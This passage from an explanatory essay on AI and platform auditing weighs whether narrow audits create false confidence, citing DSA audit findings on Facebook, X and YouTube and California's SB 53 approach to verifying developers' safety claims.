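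The audit report should disclose any gap in the evidence. If the vendor refuses to show its test results, the report can leave out the results but should mention the refusal. METR let companies withdraw silently in its pilot, but allowing this in a compulsory audit would defeat the audit's purpose.

### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A narrow or favourable audit may create false confidence, because many people will see "independently audited" and never read the exclusions. Customers may then ask fewer questions, and a regulator with limited staff may focus on other systems, so a harmful system could get less scrutiny than if nobody had audited it. CDT warns that a badly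 designed assessment system could miss both the most consequential sources of risk and the harms that affect people most.

The employer could create this impression without lying, by advertising that an independent auditor had confirmed human review of rejections and leaving out that a three-second review counts. Similarly, someone who saw only the positive conclusions about YouTube might assume that EY had given assurance on the platform's algorithms.

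Imperfect audits are still useful because they expose things that would otherwise stay hidden. Without the DSA audits, the public might not know Facebook's definition of "timely", or that X could not produce an assessment of data-related risks that it claimed to have made. Critics can also compare reports from different firms, and auditors who must repeat the work every year can improve. Auditors will probably not develop good methods unless they start with imperfect ones.

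This reply is convincing about exposing gaps, but less so about fixing them. Pornhub's auditor has reached the same negative conclusion two years in a row, and X replaced the auditor who criticised it. The fall in negative conclusions is weak evidence of better compliance, because the mix of services and auditors changed between rounds. Scott and Jahangir also note that the reports don't address whether companies keep their users safe. An imperfect audit therefore seems worthwhile if its limits are as easy to find as its conclusion and someone has the power to act on it. The objection is much stronger if the company may publish the conclusion alone.

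California's frontier AI law, SB 53, will test a related approach. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have powers to verify their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy without waiting until the risks are fully understood. The report's writers think California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI, and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.)

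For a law like SB 53, a disclaimer of opinion can be nearly as useful as an adverse opinion. If an auditor reports that a developer couldn't show who approved a release, officials know what to ask for next. Developers are less likely to point out such gaps in their own disclosures. The law also depends on companies making their safety frameworks specific, since officials can't verify vague promises. The Carnegie report says California must decide early how much detail to require.
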